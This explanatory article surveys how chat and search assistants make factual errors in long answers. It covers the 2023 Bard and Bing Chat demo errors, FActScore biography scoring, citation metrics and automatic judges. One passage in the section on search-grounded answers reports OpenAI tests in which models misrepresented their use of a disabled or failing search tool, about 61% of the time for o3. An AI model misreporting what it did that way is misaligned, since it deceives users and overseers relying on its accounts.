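# Factual errors in long answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and PaLM 2, and from search assistants such as Bing Chat and Perplexity AI

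## How chat and search systems write long answers, and how their errors are counted

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to continue the text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT let users send messages to such a model. When a user asks for a biography or an account of a medical treatment, the assistant writes several fluent paragraphs that can mix true and false statements in the same tone. Researchers call the false or unsupported statements hallucinations, though they still disagree about what the term should cover. Search assistants such as Bing Chat and Perplexity AI look up web pages before answering and put links beside their sentences. Writing from sources was meant to reduce errors, and since 2023 researchers have tested whether it does, on subjects from biographies to the day's news.

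### The systems and what became of them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The product is still running, but the model inside it has changed many times. The early studies mostly concern GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, according to endoflife.date, an independent tracker of software support. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*. Developers could still use GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software call a model, until October 23, 2026, the shutdown date in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

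Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. On May 10, Bard moved to PaLM 2, the successor to Google's April 2022 language model PaLM, as Android Authority reported that day in *Google Bard gains a huge upgrade thanks to PaLM 2* (2023). Hsiao (2024) announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* that Bard would be renamed Gemini, after Google's newer family of models, and it still has that name. Google closed its PaLM API in August 2024, though the closure notice did not cover Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses.

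Microsoft added Bing Chat to its search engine in February 2023, and Microsoft (2023) renamed it Copilot that November. Aravind Srinivas co-founded Perplexity AI in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, to build an answer engine that shows its sources, according to NDTV Profit's *'We Don't Talk About Finances'*. The company was still in business in November 2026, and one of its newer tools sends work to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A score for Perplexity may therefore describe a search system built on another company's model, in the version running at the time of the test.

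Because these systems have been renamed or retired, nobody can now put the questions from 2023 to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to see whether it makes the same errors.

### An answer written without search

An answer that a model writes from its training alone is a closed-book answer. The program splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a probability of coming next. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the slightly longer text. If $z$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

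$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid z, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

No term in that product measures whether the text is true. The probability that a certain year follows a certain name reflects patterns in text. For a famous person, the most likely year is usually correct, because thousands of documents repeat it. For an obscure person, the model still has to give a year or write that it doesn't have one.

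Under the formula, every token depends on all the earlier ones, so in a long answer, a mistake in the second sentence becomes part of the text from which the model writes the tenth. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call this snowballing, where the model elaborates on a flawed premise and keeps the story coherent.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models can make closed-book errors even when they have learned the relevant facts. The researchers took pairs of similar scientists, generated a biographical paragraph that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to name the other. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, all with search switched off, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Models that had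 correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts still made many of the errors.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a frequent association can outweigh a rarer one that the question calls for. If a prompt describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Fermi and Einstein as answers, a model may choose Einstein because his name is so often associated with "special relativity", despite the word "not". They support this with a theorem that the wrong answer is more probable than the right one by a factor of at least roughly the ratio of the two answers' frequencies in the training text. But the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem, but it used forced choices between two names, and a model writing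 a page of free prose has more room to avoid what it cannot get right.

### An answer written with search

A search-grounded answer comes from the same sort of model, after the system has retrieved web pages and placed their text before it. The two modes often live in one product. Browsing is on by default in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), while many developers call the same models without it. Details differ between products, but the sequence is roughly this:

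1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries. What can go wrong: a query that drops a condition.
2. A search engine returns a list of results. What can go wrong: nothing relevant comes back.
3. The system chooses a handful of pages. What can go wrong: an outdated or unreliable page gets in.
4. The program pastes passages from those pages into the prompt, next to the question. What can go wrong: the decisive passage stays out.
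5. The model writes the answer. What can go wrong: a misreading of the passages.
6. The system attaches citations, either during the writing or afterwards. What can go wrong: a link to the wrong page.

Step 5 repeats the closed-book procedure, except that each token's probability, $P(y_t \mid z, d, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, now also depends on the pasted text $d$. The pages usually make a correct answer more likely, but nothing in the calculation restricts the model to what they contain, and it still has the associations it learned in training.

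A model can write as though a search had worked when it had not. OpenAI tested for this by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes. In these tests, 61% of responses from o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, counted as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done, compared with 11% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

### Truth and support

The last two steps raise the question of whether the cited page supports the statement, which doesn't arise for a plain closed-book answer. People often confuse this with whether the statement is true, but a statement can be true when the cited page doesn't support it, or false when the page does.

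In an invented example, a lighthouse first shone in 1884, has a single tower 31 metres tall, and got an electric lamp in 1926. A search assistant writes four sentences about it and cites the same tourist page after each. The page gives the right year and describes one tower, but it doesn't mention the lamp and misprints the height as 41 metres.

| | The cited page supports it | The cited page does not support it |
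|---|---|---|
| True | "It first shone in 1884." | "It got an electric lamp in 1926." |
| False | "It is 41 metres tall." | "It has two towers." |

The two statements in the right-hand column are unfaithful, meaning that the source they cite does not support them, whether or not they are true. Both are content failures, because the source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the answer identifies it wrongly, for example with an invented title or the wrong authors.

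Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. In the lighthouse example, both are two out of four, or 50%. If the first sentence had a second, irrelevant link, recall would stay at 50% but precision would drop to two out of five, or 40%.

Neither measure depends on whether the statements are true. Two of the four statements are false and two lack support, but they are not the same two. The wrong height would pass a citation audit and fail a fact check, while the correct date of the lamp would fail the audit and pass the fact check. A report that a search assistant is "90% accurate" could therefore mean that 90% of its statements are true or that 90% are supported by their citations.

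### Counting errors in a long answer

The sentence "The lighthouse, which first shone in 1884, is 41 metres tall and got an electric lamp in 1926" contains three pieces of information, two of them correct, so it can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Longer answers are even harder to grade as a whole. Researchers therefore split an answer into claims, each a checkable piece of information (some papers call it an atomic fact), and check them one at a time, which produces two quite different numbers.

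The claim error rate is the share of all checked claims that are wrong. The answer error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. Suppose an answer has $n$ claims and each has the same independent chance $p$ of being wrong. All of them are right with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$\text{answer error rate} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If answers contain 35 claims each and every claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 30% of the answers will contain at least one error. If the chance is 5%, about 83% will.

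Real errors are not independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it gets half the biography wrong at once. At a claim error rate of 1%, 100 answers of 35 claims each contain 35 wrong claims. The number of faulty answers can range from 1, if all the wrong claims are in the same answer, to 35, if each is in a different one. The formula's 30% is near the top of that range, and clustering lowers the real figure, so the formula is only a guide.

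The share of answers that contain an error also depends on their length. At the same 1% error rate per claim, about 10% of 10-claim answers contain an error, compared with about 63% of 100-claim answers. A system can therefore lower this share by writing shorter answers, even if its claims are no more accurate.

OpenAI reported GPT-5's errors both per claim and per answer, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. The difference between these reductions is hard to interpret because the first covers minor and major errors and the second covers only major ones.

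A third measure, factual precision, is the share of claims in an answer that a chosen reliable source supports. It can be lower than one minus the claim error rate, because the source may omit facts that the answer gets right. If the source were an encyclopedia article that didn't mention the lamp, the correct date of 1926 would count as unsupported.

Checking claims by hand is slow, so most recent studies use a language model, usually with search, to judge another model's claims. In OpenAI's test, the judge extracted the claims and used the web to check them for errors. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of the claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. That may be true, but OpenAI also built the models being tested. With a quarter of the verdicts in dispute, a difference of one or two percentage points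 between systems may come from the judge.

### What counts as a hallucination

None of these measures handles abstention well, where a model declines to answer or writes that it does not know. In OpenAI's tests without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on about half the questions. The newer model gave about a third as many false answers, with only slightly fewer right.

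Kim and colleagues argue that "hallucination" should mean a confident incorrect response, and that answers that express doubt should be counted separately because readers at least know to check them. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should keep hallucination separate from uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

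The researchers also propose dividing confident errors into two types by asking the same question again in about ten different wordings. If any wording brings out the right answer, the model could access the knowledge, and the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, it is a "confabulation". When the researchers added one line inviting the model to admit uncertainty, confabulations fell from 36% of the wrong answers to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The tests used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short questions without search, so the percentages are weak evidence about long answers from current assistants.

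The proposal has a bigger gap for search assistants. Kim and colleagues recount that in early work on machine-written summaries, a hallucination was content unfaithful to the source, but their own definition drops that sense. Under their definition, the correct date of the lamp would not be a hallucination even if the answer linked to a page that never mentions the date. Hu and colleagues keep both senses, counting output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to its context.

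The broad definition works better for systems that cite sources. It defines a hallucination as a statement that a model presents as fact and that is either false or unsupported by anything the model relied on or cites. Requiring that the statement be presented as fact keeps the most useful part of the narrower proposal, because it excludes an honest "I don't know". Studies still define the term differently, and sometimes the definition varies within a single document. In OpenAI's system card, "hallucination rate" means the share of claims that are wrong in one test and the share of questions answered wrongly in another.

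## The errors in the first demonstrations of Bard and Bing Chat, February 2023

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented Bing Chat to reporters the next day. Both companies showed example answers that contained hallucinations. Readers found Bard's errors within two days. Finding Bing Chat's errors required checking a clothing company's financial statements, and news outlets did not report them until nearly a week after the presentation.

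### Bard and the James Webb Space Telescope

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* as an experimental service running on a small version of LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google had announced two years earlier. One use he suggested was explaining new discoveries from NASA's James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old.

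In Google's Twitter advertisement for Bard, the prompt asked which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope the user could tell a nine-year-old about, according to iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad*. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system.

In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took that picture in 2004, and James Webb only launched in 2021. Reuters was the first to report the error. Astrophysicists replied to the advertisement and pointed out that an ordinary Google search gave the right answer, according to Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error*.

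On Wednesday, February 8, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9% during trading, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Later accounts put the day's fall at between 7% and 8%. Some headlines, such as Olson's *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023), attributed the whole loss to the error. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, the Reuters reporters Coulter and Bensinger attributed the fall to both the error and a company event that day that had failed to impress. The $100 billion is a poor measure of the error's effect because the share price can't be used to separate the two causes.

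Nobody outside Google knows whether Bard consulted any web page before it wrote that sentence. Pichai wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web", but he did not explain how, or say whether the advertised answer had involved a search. Bard could have made the error without searching, by joining "first", "pictures" and "planet" to the telescope's name because the words often occur together, or it could have misread a web page about the telescope's own first picture of a planet outside the solar system.

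Searching the web might not have prevented Bard's error, despite the astrophysicists' point about Google Search. They were checking a specific claim about the first picture. A system answering the question in the advertisement would more likely have searched for the James Webb telescope's discoveries, and the pages it found might not have mentioned the telescope in Chile.

Bard made another questionable claim in Google's video demonstration, in an answer about when constellations are visible. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023) found that the months Bard gave for Orion disagreed with several sources. The answer also didn't mention that visibility depends on the observer's hemisphere.

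### Bing Chat's summary of Gap's results

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, gave the Bing Chat demonstration. He opened the investor site of the clothing retailer Gap and asked the chatbot for the "key takeaways" from its latest quarterly report. He called the result "very cool" and "a massive time savings," according to CNBC's *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*.

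Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, published the discrepancies on his blog on Monday, February 13. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of his post, *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), which quotes Bing Chat's summary line by line. Brereton told CNBC that he noticed the errors by accident while writing a comparison of the two companies' launches. Other researchers also found errors in the demonstration, and one accused him of plagiarism. Brereton denied it and suggested that they had all had the same idea of checking Microsoft's answers.

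The table below compares the summary with the figures Gap Inc. (2022) published. "Adjusted" figures leave out one-off items. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| | Bing Chat's summary | Gap's report |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Comparable sales | Up 1% | Up 1% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted (480 before adjustment) |
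| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted diluted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Sales forecast | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Possible fall of mid-single digits in the fourth quarter; no full-year figure |
| Full-year operating margin forecast | About 7% | None |
| Full-year earnings per share forecast | $1.60 to $1.75 | None |

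The summary has ten figures, counting the sales total and its growth separately, and four are correct. The gross margin figure comes from the report but is mislabeled. The other five do not appear in the report.

The text around the figures in Bing Chat's summary was also wrong. According to the summary, Gap had reaffirmed its full-year forecast, but the company had withdrawn that forecast in August. The summary also described the adjusted operating margin as excluding impairment charges and restructuring costs. Gap actually excluded a $53 million impairment charge and an $83 million gain from selling a distribution centre in Britain.

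The summary also described the $0.42 as adjusted for "tax impacts", but that adjustment doesn't produce the figure. Gap's $0.71 includes a tax benefit of about $0.33, and removing it leaves $0.38.

These errors differ from Bard's because Bing Chat had the document. Mehdi had opened it, and Bing Chat's first sentence reproduced the report's opening figures almost word for word. The program may have pasted only part of the report into the prompt, but the correct figure of 370 basis points appears just a few lines above the operating margin in the same list, so a cut between the two would be an odd coincidence. More likely, the model had the right number in its prompt and wrote a different one.

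In either case the summary was unfaithful, since it attributed figures to the report that the report does not contain. The forecasts are harder to trace. Brereton acknowledged that they might have come from a different document, but a reader who had asked for the report's takeaways would have had no reason to suspect that.

### The comparison with Lululemon

Mehdi then asked for a table comparing Gap with another clothing company, Lululemon. Besides repeating errors in Gap's operating margin and earnings per share, the table had these five wrong figures, which can be checked against Gap's report and the one that lululemon (2022) published:

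| | Bing Chat's table | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap: inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Lululemon: gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon: operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Lululemon: diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

*Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* counted three of the six figures for each company as wrong but omitted the error in Gap's inventory figure, which Brereton and CNBC both reported. With that error included, seven of the twelve figures were wrong.

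The Lululemon errors are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the Gap ones, because Mehdi had Gap's report open, while Bing Chat presumably had to find Lululemon's. The cash and inventory figures were right, so the system probably had some source for them. It may have found the correct report and miscopied the other figures, or combined several pages.

The people checking the table also made mistakes. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) gave Lululemon's adjusted operating margin for the latest quarter as 19.4%, and CNBC gave its adjusted earnings per share as $1.62. Lululemon's report lists both numbers for the same quarter of the previous year. Brereton marked Bing Chat's figure of 370 basis points as wrong because he had swapped the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

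Readers can trace the human errors to the reports, where each wrong number appears under a neighbouring label. The same is true of Bing Chat's 37.4%, but the 5.9% operating margin and the $0.42 of earnings have no visible origin.

### Vacuum cleaners, nightclubs and poets

Brereton also found errors in Bing Chat's list of pros and cons of pet vacuum cleaners. The list gave weak suction, noise and a short cord as cons of a handheld Bissell model, and cited an article that mentions none of these. The model in the article is cordless. Brereton later added that a corded version is sold under the same name and may be noisy, so some of the complaints could be true of a real product. They are still errors, because the cited article doesn't support them.

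For a trip to Mexico City, Bing Chat listed nightclubs with their opening hours. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* compared these hours with those on restaurant and travel sites. Bing Chat gave the hours of one bar, El Almacen, as 5 pm to 11 pm, while the listing gave 7 pm to 3 am. Such listings go out of date, so this is weaker evidence than the company accounts. Brereton had praised the entry for another club in the same answer, Guadalajara de Noche, as accurate, but the paper found that club's hours wrong as well.

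Another answer included Gackt, a rock singer, among top Japanese poets. The Wikipedia article that the paper checked describes him as a musician and actor and mentions no poems.

Microsoft had also published twelve demonstration examples on a web page. According to the paper, they contained at least 21 pieces of content with no basis in the sources Bing Chat had referred to. An error rate cannot be calculated from this figure because the paper does not include a count of all the statements in the examples.

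### Replies and warnings

Microsoft acknowledged the errors. A spokesperson said that the company had analysed the findings, that it expected the system to make mistakes "during this preview period", and that feedback would help to improve it. Kniskern's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* reproduces the full statement, which adds that thousands of users had found "significant value" in the product over the past week. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft also pointed out that it had run the demonstration on a preview version. These statements did not explain where the 5.9% figure had come from.

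Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said at a conference on February 13 that mistakes like Bard's were the reason Google had hesitated to release a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Gordon. In the original announcement, Pichai had promised that outside feedback and internal testing would hold Bard's answers to a high standard of "groundedness in real-world information". Google was then opening Bard only to selected testers.

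Both products carried warnings. Microsoft said that Bing Chat's responses might not always be factual and advised users to use their own judgement before making decisions. Google said that Bard might give "inaccurate or inappropriate information". When Google opened Bard to the public in March, it called the product an "early experiment" in *Try Bard and share your feedback*.

A general warning of this kind is true but of little help to readers, because it applies equally to the correct $4.04 billion sales figure and the incorrect 5.9% margin two sentences later. To tell them apart, readers had to go back to Gap's report, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

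### From two demonstrations to an error rate

Mehdi told the audience that the searches were real but that he had recorded them the day before, so Microsoft had time to check the answers. Google chose a single short exchange for its advertisement. Either nobody compared the answers with a reliable source or somebody did and missed the errors. The incidents are good evidence that such errors occur and can get past a company's own review, even in material it chose to advertise the product.

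The demonstrations provide almost no evidence of how often such errors occur. Companies tend to pick impressive-looking examples, which should make demonstrations better than ordinary use, but critics then write about the answers that went wrong, which makes the demonstrations look worse. Kniskern notes that Brereton had no complaints about the first three queries in Mehdi's presentation, including one about whether a small sofa would fit in a Honda, and those received far less attention than the Gap summary.

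The two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows how large either is. The incidents also don't show which assistant was more accurate. Bing Chat had more known errors, but Microsoft had also shown more answers, with links and documents that outsiders could check. Measuring an error rate requires choosing the questions before seeing the answers, as researchers later did when they tested biographies and audited Bing Chat's citations.

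## Biographies written by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Perplexity AI

The demonstrations of Bard and Bing Chat exposed errors but gave no error rate. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured the error rate in biographies. They chose 183 people before seeing any answers, asked three systems for a biography of each, and paid fact-checkers to compare every claim with Wikipedia. The systems were ChatGPT; InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that followed written instructions and came out in the same month as ChatGPT; and Perplexity AI, the only one that searched the web.

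Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of Perplexity AI's. Every person in the sample had a Wikipedia page, so Perplexity AI could have come close to 100% by copying that person's page.

### From a biography to a score

FActScore is a measure of factual precision. Let $y$ be an answer, $A_y$ the list of claims in it, and $C$ the reliable source, here Wikipedia. The score of one answer is

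$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} [\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,].$$

The bracket equals 1 if $C$ supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The score of a model $M$ is the average over the prompts $x$ that it answered, where $M_x$ is its answer:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,].$$

The score leaves out abstentions, so a model that declines the hardest requests is scored only on the easier ones. InstructGPT answered 99.5% of the prompts, Perplexity AI 90.7% and ChatGPT 85.8%. Min and colleagues presume that abstaining raised the scores of Perplexity AI and ChatGPT.

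They collected the data in four steps:

1. They drew the 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted candidates into 20 categories (five levels of rarity in each of four world regions) and gave each category an equal chance.
2. They sent each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name, and filtered out the abstentions. That left 505 answers.
3. InstructGPT split each sentence into claims, and human annotators revised the result. They split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
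4. Freelance fact-checkers searched the English Wikipedia and labelled each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant.

The "Not-supported" label covers claims that Wikipedia contradicts or doesn't mention. The "Irrelevant" label covers claims unrelated to the person and claims that elaborate on an earlier unsupported one.

The checking took 76 hours and cost about $2,000. Two people labelled each answer in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI.

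One sentence from the data is short enough to score by hand. In a biography of Ylona Garcia, a system wrote that she had appeared in three television shows, which it named. The sentence contains eight claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television shows | Supported |
| Garcia was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters are short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
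| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not-supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not-supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight claims are supported, so the sentence scores 50%. The two irrelevant claims may well be true, but they don't belong in a biography of Garcia if she never appeared in the shows. The checkers were instructed to delete irrelevant claims, even correct ones, as well as unsupported ones. Both kinds therefore count against the score, which is the percentage of all the system's claims that are supported.

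### The scores with and without irrelevant claims

The full results follow, with the labels as percentages. Each biography has equal weight, however long it is.

| System | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | Claims per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 34.7 | 58.3 |
| Perplexity AI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 40.8 | 71.5 |

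The score is the Supported figure divided by the share of prompts answered. For ChatGPT, 50.0 divided by 85.8 gives 58.3%.

Between ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, the unsupported share fell from 27.5% to 11.1% while the irrelevant share rose from 8.3% to 14.8%. Leaving the irrelevant claims out changes the comparison a good deal:

$$\text{ChatGPT: } \frac{50.0}{50.0+27.5} \approx 64.5\% \qquad \text{Perplexity AI: } \frac{64.9}{64.9+11.1} \approx 85.4\%.$$

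(These figures are approximate because the table gives averages over answers, not raw counts.) The gap between the two systems widens from 13 to 21 points.

The 85.4% figure is the one to use for how often a search assistant states something false about a person, but it leaves out the problem of irrelevant sentences. In 24.7% of its answers, Perplexity AI wrote at least one sentence that was irrelevant in itself, not just because it depended on an earlier mistake, compared with 1.3% for ChatGPT and 0.5% for InstructGPT. Min and colleagues attribute this to Perplexity AI copying search results that had little to do with the request. Their examples include a biography of John Estes with a sentence about William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. A reader who did not know either man could easily mistake that sentence for a fact about John.

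The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search. Perplexity AI reportedly sent snippets from a commercial search engine to an OpenAI model and told it to use nothing else. Nobody outside the company could check whether that model matched the one in ChatGPT, and hidden instructions alone can change how much a system writes or how often it abstains. Search is still the most plausible reason for the drop in unsupported claims.

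### Rare people and late sentences

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became rarer. Min and colleagues measured rarity by the larger of two counts, how often Wikipedia mentions a person and how often readers view the person's page. A "very rare" person has a count below 100, and a "very frequent" one has at least 100,000.

A model that answers without looking up sources should make more errors about obscure people than about well-known ones, but the increase was larger in biographies than in short answers. Min and colleagues report that the error rate rose fourfold, compared with 1.8 times in an earlier study of short answers.

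Perplexity AI's score also fell by half, which is more surprising because earlier work on short questions had found that models with retrieved text coped about equally well with rare and common subjects. Text existed for everyone in this sample, so the problem lay in finding it or using it. A search for an obscure name may return pages about somebody else, or too little to fill several paragraphs, but the study doesn't identify which step caused the drop.

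Wikipedia says less about obscure people, so true claims about them can count as unsupported. Min and colleagues checked this by searching the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare and very rare people. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia page did not mention. If a tenth of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about the rarest people were true, its score for them would rise from 16% to about 24%. Because the sample was small, the share could plausibly be as high as 27%, but even that would raise the score only to about 39%, half of ChatGPT's score for famous people.

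The headline figures are averages over names sampled equally from each rarity level, but people presumably ask about celebrities far more often than about someone whose page has fewer than 100 views. ChatGPT's 58.3% therefore reflects a deliberately hard set of names and is weak evidence of how accurate it was for a typical request in 2023.

Precision also fell from the beginning of a biography to the end in all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest two causes: biographies open with nationality and profession, which appear most often in the training text, and early mistakes can lead to later ones. The experiment can't separate their effects.

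The labeling rules cause some of the decline too, though the paper doesn't report how much. Claims that elaborate on an unsupported claim are labeled irrelevant, and they come after it. The checkers' instructions also apply this label to some true claims. In their example, an answer names the wrong film as Brad Johnson's debut, and the checker corrects it to *Nam Angels*. If a later sentence says that Johnson appeared in *Nam Angels*, the checker must label that claim irrelevant because the corrected text already contains it. This lowers the score even though the claim is true.

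### The errors Perplexity AI made after searching

Min and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen unsupported claims from Perplexity AI to find out why it scored only 71.5% despite having a search engine.

| Type of error | Claims |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a word, number, date or name | 10 |
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim in a less direct way | 3 |
| The relevant page never mentions something it should mention if true | 7 |
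| The claim is an opinion | 5 |
| The checker made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant to the person | 1 |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 |

In the largest group of errors, a small detail is replaced with a wrong one. For example, Perplexity AI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. The checkers finished around April 2023, so the date in the answer was still months away. These errors are similar to the ones in Bing Chat's figures for Gap, because the assistant writes about the right subject but gets a detail wrong that could have been checked against its source.

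The opinions got into the biographies in a different way. In its biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman, Perplexity AI wrote that his achievements would "surely prove to be as heroic" as his characters'. It copied the words from Wikipedia but left out that they were a quotation from Steve Rose, a writer for *The Guardian*.

In one of the indirect contradictions, Perplexity AI described William Waldegrave, a politician born in 1946, as a grandson of King James II, who died in 1701. According to Wikipedia, the king's grandson was an earlier Waldegrave, James, for whom the title held by William's father was created.

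The evidence of falsehood is weaker for the seven claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention. One is that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities, which could easily be true even if Wikipedia omits it. Another is that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. The omission is stronger evidence in her case, because neither her page nor the film's mentions the other.

Thirteen of the 30 claims contradict a sentence in Wikipedia. If the sample is typical, outright contradictions made up about 5% of Perplexity AI's labels, and the rest of the 11.1% were claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, opinions and checking mistakes. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the "unsupported" rate overstates how often Perplexity AI was plainly wrong.

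Perplexity AI's citations did not help distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones. It cited a source for 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. That difference is too small to mean much, and if citations were a useful sign of accuracy, supported sentences would have had them much more often. These percentages measure only whether a link was present. Another group audited that year whether the linked pages supported the text.

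### GPT-4 and the automatic judge

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, too much for comparing many models, so Min and colleagues built an automatic checker. InstructGPT splits each biography into claims. For each claim, a search program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model is given the passages and asked whether the claim is true or false.

They recommended two versions. One uses ChatGPT as the model. The other uses a small version of LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, and adds a second test that computes how well the words of the claim fit the text of Wikipedia. It accepts a claim only if it passes both tests. The scores from each can be set beside the human ones:

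| Who checked the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT judge | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA judge | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2% for the judge. That holds if one picks the best version for each system, but no single version tested came within two points of the human score on all three. The ChatGPT judge scored InstructGPT and ChatGPT too high, and the LLaMA judge scored Perplexity AI almost ten points too low. Someone testing a new system wouldn't know which judge to trust. Both judges ranked the three systems correctly, though, so they are safer for comparing systems than for measuring one.

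Min and colleagues used these judges to score GPT-4 and eleven other models on biographies of 500 new people. GPT-4's precision was about the same as ChatGPT's, but it made more claims per biography (60.8 versus 37.0) and abstained on fewer of the names (11.8% versus 15.8%).

Two models with the same precision can make very different numbers of unsupported claims if one writes longer biographies. Suppose ChatGPT and GPT-4 both had the 58.3% precision that human checkers gave ChatGPT. A GPT-4 biography would then contain about 35 supported claims and 25 unsupported ones, and a ChatGPT biography about 22 and 15. Whether the 13 extra supported claims are worth the ten extra unsupported ones depends on whether the reader intends to check them.

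The researchers ran human-written biographies through the same judges and found all twelve models far less accurate than the human writers. This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because the human biographies came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and were also checked against Wikipedia, so they were almost certain to score well.

These results are for models from early 2023. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on FActScore's prompts, with and without browsing, and found far fewer errors.

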